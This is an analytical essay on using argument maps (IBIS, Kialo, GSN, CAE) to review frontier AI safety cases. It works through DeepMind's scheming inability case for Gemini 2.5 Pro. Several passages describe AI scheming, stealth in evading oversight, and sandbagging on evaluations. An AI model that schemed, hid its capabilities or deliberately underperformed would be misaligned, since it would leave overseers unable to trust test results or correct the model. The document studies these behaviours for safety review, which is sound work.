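# Argument maps as a format for reviewing AI safety cases

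## What a reviewer of an AI safety case has to check

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries have written them for decades, often to satisfy a regulator before a system goes into use. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have begun to write them too.

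The argument in a safety case can run to hundreds of pages of prose. Its authors can also draw it as an argument map, a diagram whose nodes are statements or questions and whose links show which nodes support, attack or answer others. Whether the map makes the safety case easier to audit depends on what the auditor has to do.

*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues for safety "in a given operational context". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) adds that the argument should be defensible, which is what a reviewer tests. The wider term "assurance case" covers the same kind of argument about any property, such as security or reliability.

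*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false, evidence as concrete facts about the system (test results, specifications, simulations), and an argument as the link between the two. Lower claims support higher ones, up to the top claim that the whole case exists to justify. The remaining part of a safety case is context, which specifies the system the claim is about, who uses it and where. A model might be safe enough in a sealed test environment but not with write access to live servers.

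### An example: the DeepMind inability case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a short safety case with an unusually explicit structure, on scheming by its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) says AI systems are scheming when they "hide their true capabilities and objectives and covertly pursue misaligned goals". DeepMind assumed for the sake of argument that the model might have bad goals, and argued that it lacked the skills to do severe harm in pursuit of them. Safety researchers call this an inability argument.

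Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, number the claims roughly as follows:

- C1: Model X, in deployment Y, could not cause severe harm even if misaligned.
  - C1.1: To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness.
    - C1.1.1: It would need stealth at the level of the best humans. The support offered is that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and that AI systems will face oversight at least as strong.
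    - C1.1.2: It would need at least basic situational awareness. The support offered is expert consensus.
  - C1.2: The model lacks one or the other.
    - C1.2.1: It lacks top human-level stealth, because it does worse than humans on proxy tasks that reflect the stealth real scheming would take.
    - C1.2.2: It lacks sufficient situational awareness, because it fails proxy tasks that a model with basic awareness would pass.

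Stealth means acting without the overseers noticing. Situational awareness covers a model knowing facts about itself and its deployment, using those facts to get something done, and looking for more. DeepMind ran five evaluations for stealth and eleven for situational awareness. One stealth task required the model to hide traces of its actions. Most of the situational awareness tasks depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file before it could finish its job.

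Write H for "the model causes severe harm by scheming", S for "it has the stealth" and A for "it has the awareness". The skeleton is then:

- H → (S and A)
- not S, or not A
- therefore not H

"Not S, or not A" is another way of denying "S and A", and without both of them there is no H. The form is valid. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion therefore has to doubt C1.1 or C1.2, or else find a word that changes meaning between them. (The wording does move from "basic" awareness in C1.1 to "sufficient" awareness in C1.2, which is the sort of thing to check.)

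Because of the "or", the awareness evidence can still support the conclusion if the stealth evidence fails, provided that severe harm requires both abilities. If either ability were enough on its own, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacks both. But the evidence for both halves of C1.2 could fail together because, as DeepMind itself noted, the model might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or recognised that it was taking a test.

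### Who reviews, and for what decision

Yu and colleagues, following the safety researcher Tim Kelly, describe how review works in established safety engineering. A developer prepares the case and reviews it internally, and a certification authority decides whether to accept it, usually before the system goes into use. For frontier AI, the decisions are more varied. A company may need to decide whether to continue a training run, let its own staff use a model, or release it to the public. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that governments consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future regulation.

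The reviewer has to know which of these decisions the case is meant to support, since an argument that is good enough for a research paper may fall well short of what a release requires. This can be hard to find out. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the DeepMind case had fed into the deployment of Gemini 2.5 or was exploratory research. They also say that outside review is needed basically because developers who write their own cases are prone to confirmation bias and have a stake in the answer.

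### The reviewer's tasks

A reviewer first has to identify the top claim, the claims that support it and what the terms mean. Barrett and colleagues want reviewers to establish exactly which safety property the case covers ("severe harm" needs a threshold), as well as the system, its environment and the period for which the case is valid. The system needs to be specified because "Model X" could mean the bare language model or the model together with its tools, memory and guardrails, and a test of the bare model may not carry over to the larger system. The period matters because developers keep improving their models. For example, a case may rely on an AI agent lacking situational awareness while the developer is working to add it because it makes the agent more useful.

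A reviewer also has to check whether the case is complete. A careful reader can spot gaps inside the argument, such as a claim with no support or an undefined key term. Gaps in coverage are harder to spot, because a route to harm that the developer never thought of won't appear in the text. Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to list possible routes to harm on their own and then compare their list with the developer's. They also suggest that reviewers write their list before reading the developer's, which would otherwise steer their thinking.

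To test each inference, a reviewer asks whether the support, if true, would be enough for the claim. The warrant is the stated reason why it would be enough. A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the argument, and there are two kinds. A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim. DeepMind noted one against its own case, that a model with superhuman coding ability might do harm without setting off any oversight and so would not need top human-level stealth. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between a claim and its support without contradicting the claim. Sandbagging is an example, because it makes a low score poor evidence that the model lacks stealth.

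Weighing the evidence is a different skill from checking logic. The question is how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false, which one can write as a ratio:

P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without stealth gets a low score on the stealth tasks 90% of the time, and a model with stealth does so 10% of the time. The ratio is 9, so a low score is strong evidence that the model lacks stealth. Now suppose that a stealthy model would hide its ability and so score low 60% of the time. The ratio drops to 1.5, and the same score is very weak evidence. In practice nobody has good numbers for these rates. For that reason, and because the pieces of evidence overlapped, Barrett and colleagues reported their judgements in words such as "moderate" and "weak". They broke the problem into more tractable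 questions: whether the tasks measure the ability in question, whether the model's poor performance on them is robust, and whether the result transfers to real deployment.

Some doubt will remain at the end of a review, and the reviewer has to judge whether it is acceptable for the decision at hand. Kelly, as reported by Yu and colleagues, says a certifier accepts a case that has no major flaws in its reasoning or weaknesses in its evidence. Assurance 2.0, the review method that Barrett and colleagues used, is stricter and allows no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. If defeaters remain in a safety-critical case, Barrett and colleagues want someone to have assessed, communicated and accepted the risk. How much rigour to demand depends on how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems it could reach, and whether anyone could still control it once it began.

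### Why long prose gets in the way

To make any of these checks, the reviewer has to be able to see the argument, which may be the hardest part in a large prose document. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents (Maksimov et al., 2019, cited in Yu et al.). A reviewer testing one inference needs the claim, everything that supports it and the conditions on both, which may be in different chapters or documents. To check completeness, the reviewer needs to see all the claims together.

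Safety engineers call digging through a safety case "industrial archaeology". Yu and colleagues list what makes it slow: unclear English, ambiguity, and cross-references that interrupt the reasoning. Reviewers who have to dig may also settle for a superficial review of the presentation and hardly examine the structure or content. Safety case authors make this worse when they assume that the reviewer knows the system as well as they do, which is rarely true.

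Published AI safety cases are much shorter, but they can have a similar problem when the argument is spread over a research paper, a safety framework and a model card (the summary document that accompanies a model).

Yu and colleagues write that graphical notations address these difficulties. This seems partly plausible, since a diagram puts a claim next to its support and makes an empty branch easy to see. Experiments on readers are needed to show whether they then catch more flaws. Diagrams also give only limited help with weighing evidence, because the test reports behind each node are as long as before.

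### Practice in late 2026

Safety cases are partly in use at AI companies and partly still a goal. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

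In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing (2026) describes OpenAI's review procedure. After a team has written its case, another team member looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and if a new problem such as a security flaw might invalidate it, OpenAI is to start a plan for pausing the affected runs. The dissent report is in effect a place for defeaters, but it only partly addresses the worry about incentives because its author works for the same company.

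OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, sets out safeguards by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale after release. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves to the next stage, and has introduced safety cases as part of this system. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from the same week, names four outside organisations that are assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

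The law requires less structure than this. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify what they say. The title of *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) summarises this model. In putting the law into effect, California has to decide, among other things, how detailed the companies' published frameworks should be. OpenAI (2026) responded in May with a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices line up with SB 53 and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

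*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify companies' safety claims with deep access to non-public information. It defines four levels of assurance, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level. Each finding would come with its assumptions and validity conditions, and would lapse automatically if a key assumption failed. A reviewer working to that standard would have to trace which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

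Some people want the review to have much heavier consequences. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes and rejects a proposal to make companies halt development whenever outside auditors find their safety cases unconvincing. Westover's main objection to the review itself is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would fall back on unprincipled judgement and commercial pressure would push them towards approval. If that is right, no format can make the most important cases compelling, because the argument itself is missing, though an argument map might make the gap harder to gloss over.

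None of these company, legal or audit schemes appears to prescribe a notation. OpenAI's guidelines, as Bu reports them, specify who reviews a case and what it covers. SB 53 leaves the design of risk management to the companies. Brundage and colleagues want a standard structure for the auditor's report, which is a separate document from the developer's argument. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers to help develop best practice but says it does not want to mandate requirements. Barrett and colleagues come closest by asking developers to provide the case in a structured form such as CAE (Claims, Arguments, Evidence), so that reviewers do not have to rebuild it from scattered documents. This is non-binding advice from one review team.

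## Maps built around questions: IBIS, Compendium and Kialo

Question-based argument maps start from a question that a group has to settle, and gather the possible answers with reasons for and against each. Most safety-case diagrams start instead from a claim that somebody wants to defend. Question-based maps come from public planning and software design, where people often disagree about what the problem is. The reviewer of a safety case is in a different position, because the developer has already picked the answer and has to show that it holds. This difference causes several of the weaknesses of question-based maps in safety-case review.

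### IBIS

*Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (Kunz and Rittel, 1970) describes the issue-based information system, or IBIS. According to the abstract, reproduced by the CogNexus Institute, IBIS is meant to help groups such as government bodies identify, structure and settle issues in political planning. Government agencies were already testing three manually operated versions.

An IBIS map has three main elements:

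- An issue is a question that the group needs to answer.
- A position is one possible answer to it.
- An argument is a reason for or against a position.

Kunz and Rittel also listed topics, questions of fact and "model problems", which the best-known later versions leave out.

In IBIS, a position responds to an issue, and an argument supports or objects to a position. *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (Noble and Rittel, 1988) also lets an argument support or object to another argument. Participants can raise new issues at any point, each with its own positions and arguments. In the basic scheme an argument can't attach directly to an issue, so anyone who offers a reason has to say which position it supports or objects to. The hypertext versions of the 1980s had more link types. The Electronic Labyrinth's *IBIS* lists nine, including ones for marking an item as a more general version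 of another or as its replacement.

Rittel intended IBIS for what he called "wicked" problems. *Negotiating the Construction of Organisational Memory Using Hypermedia Argument Spaces* (Buckingham Shum, 1996) summarises these as problems that the people involved can't agree how to define, with no clear stopping point and no objective measure of success. Whether to release a powerful AI model is arguably a wicked problem, since people disagree about what counts as severe harm and how much risk is tolerable. Whether a given safety case supports its top claim is a much narrower question.

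### gIBIS, Compendium and dialogue mapping

In the late 1980s Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman turned IBIS into a computer program, gIBIS (graphical IBIS), in which a team mapped its debate as linked boxes. Researchers wanted such tools for recording design rationale, the reasons behind design decisions. They expected engineers to enter their issues and arguments during meetings, and their successors to look up years later why the team had rejected an option.

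A commercial successor, QuestMap, followed in the early 1990s. It added a hammer icon for marking a decision, and reference nodes that opened reports, spreadsheets or video. Users could also put the same node into several maps, but most did not understand this feature and never used it, according to *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking* (Conklin, Selvin and colleagues, 2003). Albert Selvin and Maarten Sierhuis, who did use it, went on to start Compendium. QuestMap did not survive in the market.

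Compendium is a free program that keeps its nodes in a database, so a correction to one node shows up in every map that contains it. This would be useful in a safety case, where a single evaluation may support several claims. If the evaluation turns out to be flawed, the reviewer needs to find all of those claims. Users can also prepare templates of standard questions and tag nodes with keywords to collect them later, for example to list all the open action items.

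Compendium has a serious limitation for auditing. Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005), in *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*, acknowledge that a user can join any two nodes with any type of link, and that the program comes with no structural checks. It won't flag an unsupported claim, or two claims that rest on each other. Other programs can read the database, so someone could write such checks.

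Compendium is also old. Its developers released the full source code in January 2009, and a group of users started a continuation called CompendiumNG in 2012, whose last release was in January 2014. People can still download Compendium, but nobody actively maintains it, so a company would have to think carefully before putting confidential material about an unreleased model into it.

Dialogue mapping, the practice that developed alongside these tools, doesn't depend on any one program. A facilitator listens to a meeting and draws the discussion as an IBIS map on a screen that everyone can see, checking with the speakers that each node says what they meant. Buckingham Shum and colleagues report that this usefully slows meetings down and makes disagreements somewhat less heated, because people object more to the node on the screen than to the colleague who proposed it. They also report that,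 after a while, participants become unhappy if the facilitator leaves out something they said.

### Kialo

Kialo, a debate website that launched in 2017, has a simpler format. A debate begins with a thesis, or with several competing ones, such as different policy options. Users write claims under a thesis in two columns, pro and con, and every claim can have pros and cons of its own, forming a tree. A claim must be shorter than 500 characters and can link to outside sources. Comments that make no self-contained point are against the rules, but each claim has a separate discussion tab where users can ask for evidence or propose better wording. If one con applies in several places, moderators can link it to each one. Organisations can also hold private debates.

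Kialo users can vote on the thesis and on the "impact" of each claim, which is how much it affects the claim above it. Kialo sorts the claims by their average rating. A "perspectives" feature shows the ratings of one group, such as the people who oppose the thesis, or of a single contributor.

These votes are hard to use in a safety review. Under Assurance 2.0, the review method from the previous section, one credible doubt is enough to block acceptance if it could change the conclusion. Suppose nine reviewers rate an objection as unimportant and the tenth, the only specialist in that kind of test, rates it as decisive. The average is low, so the objection moves down the list. The perspectives feature would help a reader who already knew whose ratings to look up.

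The votes are also spread thinly. By July 2023 Kialo had, by its own count, over 720,000 claims and over a million votes, or roughly 1.4 votes per claim. Popular debates get far more, so many claims presumably get none.

### The DeepMind argument in both formats

An IBIS map of DeepMind's inability argument might look like this:

- Issue: Could Model X, in deployment Y, cause severe harm if misaligned?
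  - Position: No.
    - Supporting argument: Severe harm would take both stealth and situational awareness.
      - Objecting argument: A model with superhuman coding ability might do harm without setting off any oversight.
    - Supporting argument: The model does worse than humans on the stealth tasks.
      - New issue: Did the model underperform on purpose?
        - Position: No.
        - Position: Yes.
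        - Position: Nobody can tell from these tests.
    - Supporting argument: The model fails the awareness tasks.
  - Position: Yes.

In Kialo, it might look like this:

- Thesis: Model X, in deployment Y, could not cause severe harm even if misaligned.
  - Pro: Severe harm would take both stealth and situational awareness.
    - Pro: Human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the model will face oversight at least as strong.
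    - Con: A model with superhuman coding ability might do harm without setting off any oversight.
  - Pro: The model lacks stealth or lacks awareness.
    - Pro: It does worse than humans on the stealth tasks.
      - Con: It might have underperformed on purpose.
    - Pro: It fails the awareness tasks.
      - Con: It might have underperformed on purpose.

A clear advantage of the IBIS version is that it gives the answer "Yes" its own place on the map. DeepMind's case gives no arguments for that answer, so the branch is empty, and a reviewer may feel some pressure to fill it with routes to harm. A reviewer would not see this gap in a safety case that contains only the developer's claims. The Kialo version stays closer to the developer's structure and is probably quicker to read.

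DeepMind's two main claims, that severe harm requires both abilities and that the model lacks one of them, support the conclusion only as a pair. But Kialo displays them as two independent pros, so if someone refutes the first, the second still appears as support for the thesis. The IBIS map has the same problem, and it also leaves out the step that connects the test results to the conclusion.

One level down, the argument needs only one of two claims to hold: either the model lacks stealth or it lacks awareness. In Kialo, this part of the tree has the same shape as the part above it, where the argument needs both of its claims.

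The difference can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer is 70% confident in each of two claims and treats them as independent. The chance that the support holds is:

- if either claim is enough: 1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.91
- if the argument needs both: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

So the same drawing can stand for a fairly strong argument or for one that is slightly more likely to fail than to hold. (For DeepMind's tests 0.91 would be too generous, because sandbagging could spoil both sets of results at once.)

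Kialo has no proper place for an undercutting defeater such as sandbagging, which casts doubt on the link between a test result and the conclusion drawn from it. A user can only enter it as a con under the test result, as if it contradicted the result, and a developer could truthfully reply that the score is correct. Impact votes are similarly ambiguous because a low rating may mean that the voter thinks the claim is false, or that it is true but irrelevant.

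**Evidence as distinct from opinion.** The expert consensus and the test results that DeepMind relied on would both appear in either map as ordinary supporting arguments, and so would a reviewer's hunch. Kunz and Rittel separated questions of fact from issues in 1970. QuestMap and Compendium have reference nodes, and Kialo has links to sources, so a careful author can point to the test report. But none of this shows a reader how strongly the report bears on the claim.

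An IBIS map can record the issues, positions and arguments in a debate without recording that the debate ended. QuestMap's hammer icon and Compendium's decision node partly fix this by showing which position the group chose. A certifier also needs to record who accepted the conclusion, for which version of the system, and with what remaining doubts. Users would have to write this into the node as text. Kialo has only a poll showing the distribution of votes on the thesis.

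Users can work around some of these gaps with conventions, such as writing "both of the following" in a node or starting every test result with the word "evidence". The software doesn't check for these, so they work only as long as everybody remembers to use them.

Buckingham Shum describes a richer notation, the Decision Representation Language, in which people can dispute the links between statements as well as the statements themselves. That would handle the sandbagging objection properly. He nevertheless preferred lighter notations, because people have to use them quickly and intuitively in meetings. This is a good reason for design meetings but a much weaker one for safety cases, which people can write and review slowly.

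### Evidence from the field

The case for issue maps rests mainly on reports from projects that used them. *Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System* (Yakemovic and Conklin, 1990) describes one at the computer company NCR. Because it covers a single project, it can't show whether the engineers would have done as well with ordinary minutes. Buckingham Shum and colleagues, including Conklin, later wrote that gIBIS had "limited success" in an industrial case study by Yakemovic and Conklin. That was enough to encourage the launch of QuestMap, which had "a few isolated cases" of extended industrial use, one lasting about a decade.

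It is unclear whether the diagram is what makes these maps useful. One of the case studies of design memory that Buckingham Shum considers most significant used a textual outline. If an indented list of questions and answers gives most of the benefit, a reviewer could write one in a word processor.

NASA used Compendium in mission planning. In one project, a crew simulating a Mars mission mapped its meetings in Compendium while a camera recorded them, and a science team on Earth then had to work out what the crew had decided and why. An extension called Meeting Replay linked the map to the video. A scientist could click on an argument and watch the discussion from shortly before someone added it, or use a timeline to jump to a speaker or topic. Buckingham Shum and colleagues describe how the tool worked but don't report measuring whether it helped the scientists understand the decisions better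 or faster.

The setting is nevertheless quite similar to a safety review, because one team has to reconstruct the reasoning of another team that it can't easily question. The scientists could use the recording to check the map against what people had said, whereas an outside reviewer of an AI safety case usually gets only the finished argument.

Another project used Compendium for a company-wide risk assessment before the year 2000, when many organisations feared that date errors would crash their computers. Expert staff answered a template of questions in a map, and the team then exported the same map as a data flow diagram and as a requirements document, so people only had to enter the information once. By 2005, people had used Compendium on over 100 projects in ten years and downloaded it more than 3,500 times.

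These figures show that some people found the tool worth using, but they are little evidence of whether it improved anybody's decisions. Buckingham Shum and colleagues acknowledge that the field evidence is "often anecdotal" and comes from practitioners with no interest in writing research papers. *Design rationale* (Burge, 2008), a survey of the wider field, found that many, if not most, rationale projects had received little or no empirical evaluation in more than 30 years of research.

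### The cost of formal note-taking

Most teams never adopted these tools, and the usual explanation is the work they require. Conklin and colleagues recount that soon after the first systems came into use, there were reports of "cognitive overhead" (the mental effort of using the notation) and "premature structuring" (having to sort ideas into categories before they are clear). A 1994 survey by Buckingham Shum and Nick Hammond found rather weak evidence that the tools were usable or useful, given the effort spent building them. In 1999 Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall found the same pattern of failure in many kinds of interactive system that relied on users' willingness to structure their information.

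A study of software designers who were learning a similar notation on paper helps to explain why. Buckingham Shum and colleagues summarise its finding that the designers had to juggle four tasks at once:

- unbundling, or separating ideas that somebody had expressed together
- classifying each idea as one of the permitted types
- naming it briefly but meaningfully
- linking it to the right place in the structure

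Suppose a reviewer says in a meeting that the stealth scores are weak evidence because the model may have been holding back, and that good coding skills might be enough for it to do harm anyway. The note-taker has to recognize two separate objections, choose a node type for each, word them, and attach the first to the test result and the second to the premise that the model needs both abilities to do harm. The discussion has moved on by the time the note-taker finishes.

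Recording arguments also takes work from some people and benefits others. Buckingham Shum and colleagues cite the computer scientist Jonathan Grudin's point that group software can't work under those conditions. No designer will carefully record reasons for the sake of an unknown future colleague. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991), in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, drew a similar lesson from their own systems: "Argumentation does not naturally serve design; it must be made to do so."

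Compendium's developers reply that a trained facilitator can do the extra work. The other people in the meeting then have almost nothing to learn, and they benefit straight away because they can see whether the facilitator has recorded their point correctly. This seems right, and the developers took the problem seriously, since Buckingham Shum co-wrote the 1994 survey. But they were also promoting their own tool, and their approach requires a skilled person at every meeting. Two-day courses exist, and novices can apparently get some personal value from the program within days, but confident use in meetings takes longer. Not everyone who attends a course later uses the method at work.

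The objection is somewhat weaker for safety cases. A developer needs a reviewer's approval for its safety case, so the reviewer can require a particular format, whereas a design team's rationale may never be read. The developer also has to write out the argument anyway, so the only extra work is whatever a map takes beyond prose. However, people who fill in a map only because they have to may do it badly.

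A facilitator for AI safety reviews would need technical knowledge as well. Someone who can't tell the stealth evaluations from the awareness evaluations will put objections in the wrong place on the map. And if the developer employs the facilitator, the developer has some control over the wording of each criticism.

### A log of reviewers' questions

Given these gaps, IBIS and Kialo look like poor formats for the safety case itself. GSN and CAE, the claim-based notations covered in the next section, are designed for that purpose. Question-based maps might still be useful alongside one of them, as a log of what reviewers asked and how the developer answered. This is an inference from what the formats can do, and none of the studies above tested it.

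A reviewer who doubted a claim would attach an issue to it. For the claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth, the issue might be "How do we know the model was trying?" The developer would respond with one or more positions, perhaps that scores stayed low even after extra training on similar tasks, or that the doubt is fair and the claim should be weaker. Both sides could add arguments and link to test reports. The reviewer would close the issue with a decision node containing a name, a date and any remaining doubt.

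The closest precedent is a worked example in which Buckingham Shum and colleagues map a security argument in Compendium. A simple personnel system must show data only to human resources (HR) staff. When the analyst tries to argue that it does, one question has no answer: "How do we know that 'Users' consists of HR staff?" The analyst therefore adds authentication and authorisation to the system, then makes the argument again. Some lines of questioning about how parts of the system behave could go on forever, so the analyst eventually takes certain answers on trust and records them in the argument as "trust assumptions". Buckingham Shum and colleagues add that dialogue mapping could have recorded how people agreed on those assumptions. The example is small and did not come from a real review, but it has the features a question log would need: a question that exposes a gap, a change in response,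 and a record of the remaining trust assumptions.

In this role most of the missing features would matter less. The claim-based map would show which premises jointly support a claim and where the evidence goes. The log would only have to hold open questions, competing answers and reasons, which is what Kunz and Rittel designed IBIS for. It should also take less effort, since reviewers already write down their questions in emails or margin comments, and the reviewer who asks a question is also the one who wants to see whether it has an answer. The log would be especially useful at the next review after the developer updates the model, because a new reviewer could see which answers depended on the old version and ask those questions again.

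OpenAI's dissent reports and the training team's responses already form this kind of exchange. Attaching each criticism and response to a particular claim would make it easier to see which criticisms the team had not answered.

The issue trackers that software teams use for bugs could do much of this, and people already know how to use them. IBIS would add rival answers to each question, with arguments for and against each answer. This is probably worth doing only for the few questions on which the developer and the reviewer disagree. For the rest, recording the question, the answer and the date would be enough.

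Some of the software already exists. Emmet and Cleland (2002) describe ASCE, a safety case editor from the consultancy Adelard that combines diagrams with narrative text, so safety case tools have long had room for written discussion next to the map. A rule about where to record answers is a more important safeguard. If the developer answers a question by adding an assumption, such as that the model will never have write access to live servers, that assumption has to go into the safety case as well as the log. Otherwise the reviewer closes the question, and the next person to read the argument won't know that it depends on the answer.

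## Maps built around claims: GSN and CAE

The two main claim-based notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Both work down from the developer's conclusion through supporting claims to the evidence. Unlike IBIS and Kialo, both also have a separate shape for the reasoning that connects one claim to another.

### The elements of GSN

Researchers at the University of York created GSN in the early 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on argument. Yu and colleagues call it the most used graphical notation for assurance cases. Volunteers from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British organisation for safety engineers, now maintain the rules. The third version is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), which defines six core elements:

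- A goal (a rectangle) is a claim.
- A strategy (a parallelogram) describes how the goals below it support the goal above it.
- A solution (a circle) is a reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report.
- A context (a box with rounded sides) defines a term or limits the scope of a goal or strategy.
- An assumption (an oval marked A) is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.
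- A justification (an oval marked J) gives the author's reason for a claim, its wording or a choice of strategy.

GSN connects these elements with two kinds of arrow. A "SupportedBy" arrow runs from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, or from a strategy to a goal. An "InContextOf" arrow attaches contexts, assumptions and justifications to goals and strategies. One goal can support several others, but no goal may support itself through a loop. A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy marks it as undeveloped, meaning the author has not argued for it yet.

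A context or an assumption applies to everything below the point where it attaches, whereas a justification applies only to its own element. If a developer assumes near the top of the map that the model has no write access to live servers, all the claims below that point depend on the assumption, even though it isn't repeated next to them. A reviewer checking a low-level claim therefore has to read the contexts and assumptions above it as well as the support below it.

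The shapes help only if authors use them correctly. SCSC lists putting a claim inside a strategy as a common mistake. For example, the strategy "argue over the known routes to harm, which are complete" makes the large claim that the known routes are the only ones, and no goal below the strategy will support it. Authors also put evidence and assumptions into context boxes, where they look like background. In one of SCSC's examples, the statement "System has no common mode failures" is attached as context to a system's failure rate. It should be an assumption, since the failure rate could be badly wrong if the statement is false.

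GSN handles joint premises better than Kialo does. All the support arrows under a goal form a single inference, which SCSC calls "indivisible". The inference is that if the supporting goals are all true, together they establish the goal above.

An author can also put a small solid square on an arrow to show that a separate argument justifies that link. SCSC's example is an insulin pump whose safety case relies on a design document. A square on the document leads to an argument that the document is trustworthy. A square on the arrow leads to an argument that it is the appropriate document to use, which is needed because a patient might have altered the pump since the document was written. The same two doubts arise when a safety case cites a report about a model that the developer has since updated.

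### Challenges and defeat

GSN had no standard way to draw an objection until 2021, when the third version added a "dialectic extension". SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) refers to criticisms of bias in safety cases by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft.

A reviewer challenges part of an argument by drawing a dashed arrow to it from a goal or a solution. The target can be any element or arrow, including another challenge. A challenge expressed as a goal is complete only when it has its own evidence. If the challenge succeeds, the reviewer puts an X over the target. The developer can respond by changing the argument or by challenging the challenge. If the response succeeds, the X moves to the challenge and the original target is restored.

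Reviewers have to choose carefully what to challenge. SCSC warns that it is "all too easy" to challenge valid evidence when the problem is the conclusion the author draws from it. In Kialo, anyone who raises sandbagging has to make this mistake, but in GSN the reviewer can challenge the inference instead of the result. If several goals support the claim together, the reviewer first has to insert a strategy to represent the joint inference, since no single arrow does.

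An X can have two meanings. In SCSC's worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone draws it, and the target stays defeated until someone else counters the challenge. SCSC also permits a process in which a challenge only raises a doubt for later discussion. Reviewers should agree on one meaning before they start, or they may read the same map differently.

Experts judge how far a defeat spreads. In SCSC's example, a goal rests on three branches, which could be arguments about the product, the development process and experience in the field. A challenge defeats one branch, and the experts decide that the goal still holds with weaker support. In another argument, losing one branch might defeat the whole case. The diagram looks the same either way, so SCSC suggests explaining the decision in the accompanying text.

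SCSC also allows the developer to keep the challenges in the final map, hide them in a separate layer or leave them in an earlier version. An outside reviewer who receives a map with no challenges can't tell whether they were answered or never raised, and should probably ask for the earlier versions.

### The DeepMind argument in GSN

The text below presents DeepMind's inability argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro as a GSN map. Each strategy is listed before the goals it connects. "Added" marks items missing from the numbered claims in the first section.

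- Goal G1: Model X, in deployment Y, could not cause severe harm even if misaligned.
  - Context: what Model X includes, and what deployment Y is. (Added)
  - Context: how much harm counts as severe. (Added)
  - Strategy: argue that severe harm takes two abilities and that the model lacks at least one.
  - Goal G2: To cause severe harm, the model would need both stealth and situational awareness.
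    - Goal G3: It would need stealth at the level of the best humans.
      - Goal G4: Human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Undeveloped. (Mark added)
      - Goal G5: AI systems will face oversight at least as strong. Undeveloped. (Mark added)
      - Challenge to G3: A model with superhuman coding ability might do harm without setting off any oversight.
    - Goal G6: It would need at least basic situational awareness.
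      - Solution: a document recording the expert consensus. (Added)
  - Goal G7: The model lacks stealth or lacks awareness.
    - Goal G8: It lacks top human-level stealth.
      - Strategy S2: argue from performance on proxy tasks.
      - Goal G9: The model does worse than humans on the tasks.
        - Solution: results of the five stealth evaluations.
      - Goal G10: The tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming would take. Undeveloped. (Mark added)
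      - Challenge to S2: The model might have underperformed on purpose.
    - Goal G11: It lacks sufficient situational awareness.
      - The same structure as under G8, with the eleven awareness evaluations.

The most useful additions are probably GSN's "undeveloped" marks. In prose, it is easy to miss the premise that AI systems will face oversight at least as strong as human employees do. A GSN author has to support the premise, mark it as undeveloped or declare it as an assumption, and each of these gives the reviewer something to ask about. A GSN solution has to be a reference to evidence, not a claim, so an author who wants to write "expert consensus" has to cite a document that somebody can open, and will notice if none exists.

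GSN's rules don't require the author to mention sandbagging, so the map would still be correct GSN without that challenge. It would also be correct without G10, because an author may connect G8 directly to a single goal about the test scores.

### CAE and the missing warrant

Adelard, the consultancy behind the ASCE safety case editor, developed CAE as a simpler notation. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes only three elements. A claim corresponds to a GSN goal, an argument to a strategy, and evidence to a solution. Definitions and scope go into the text of the claim.

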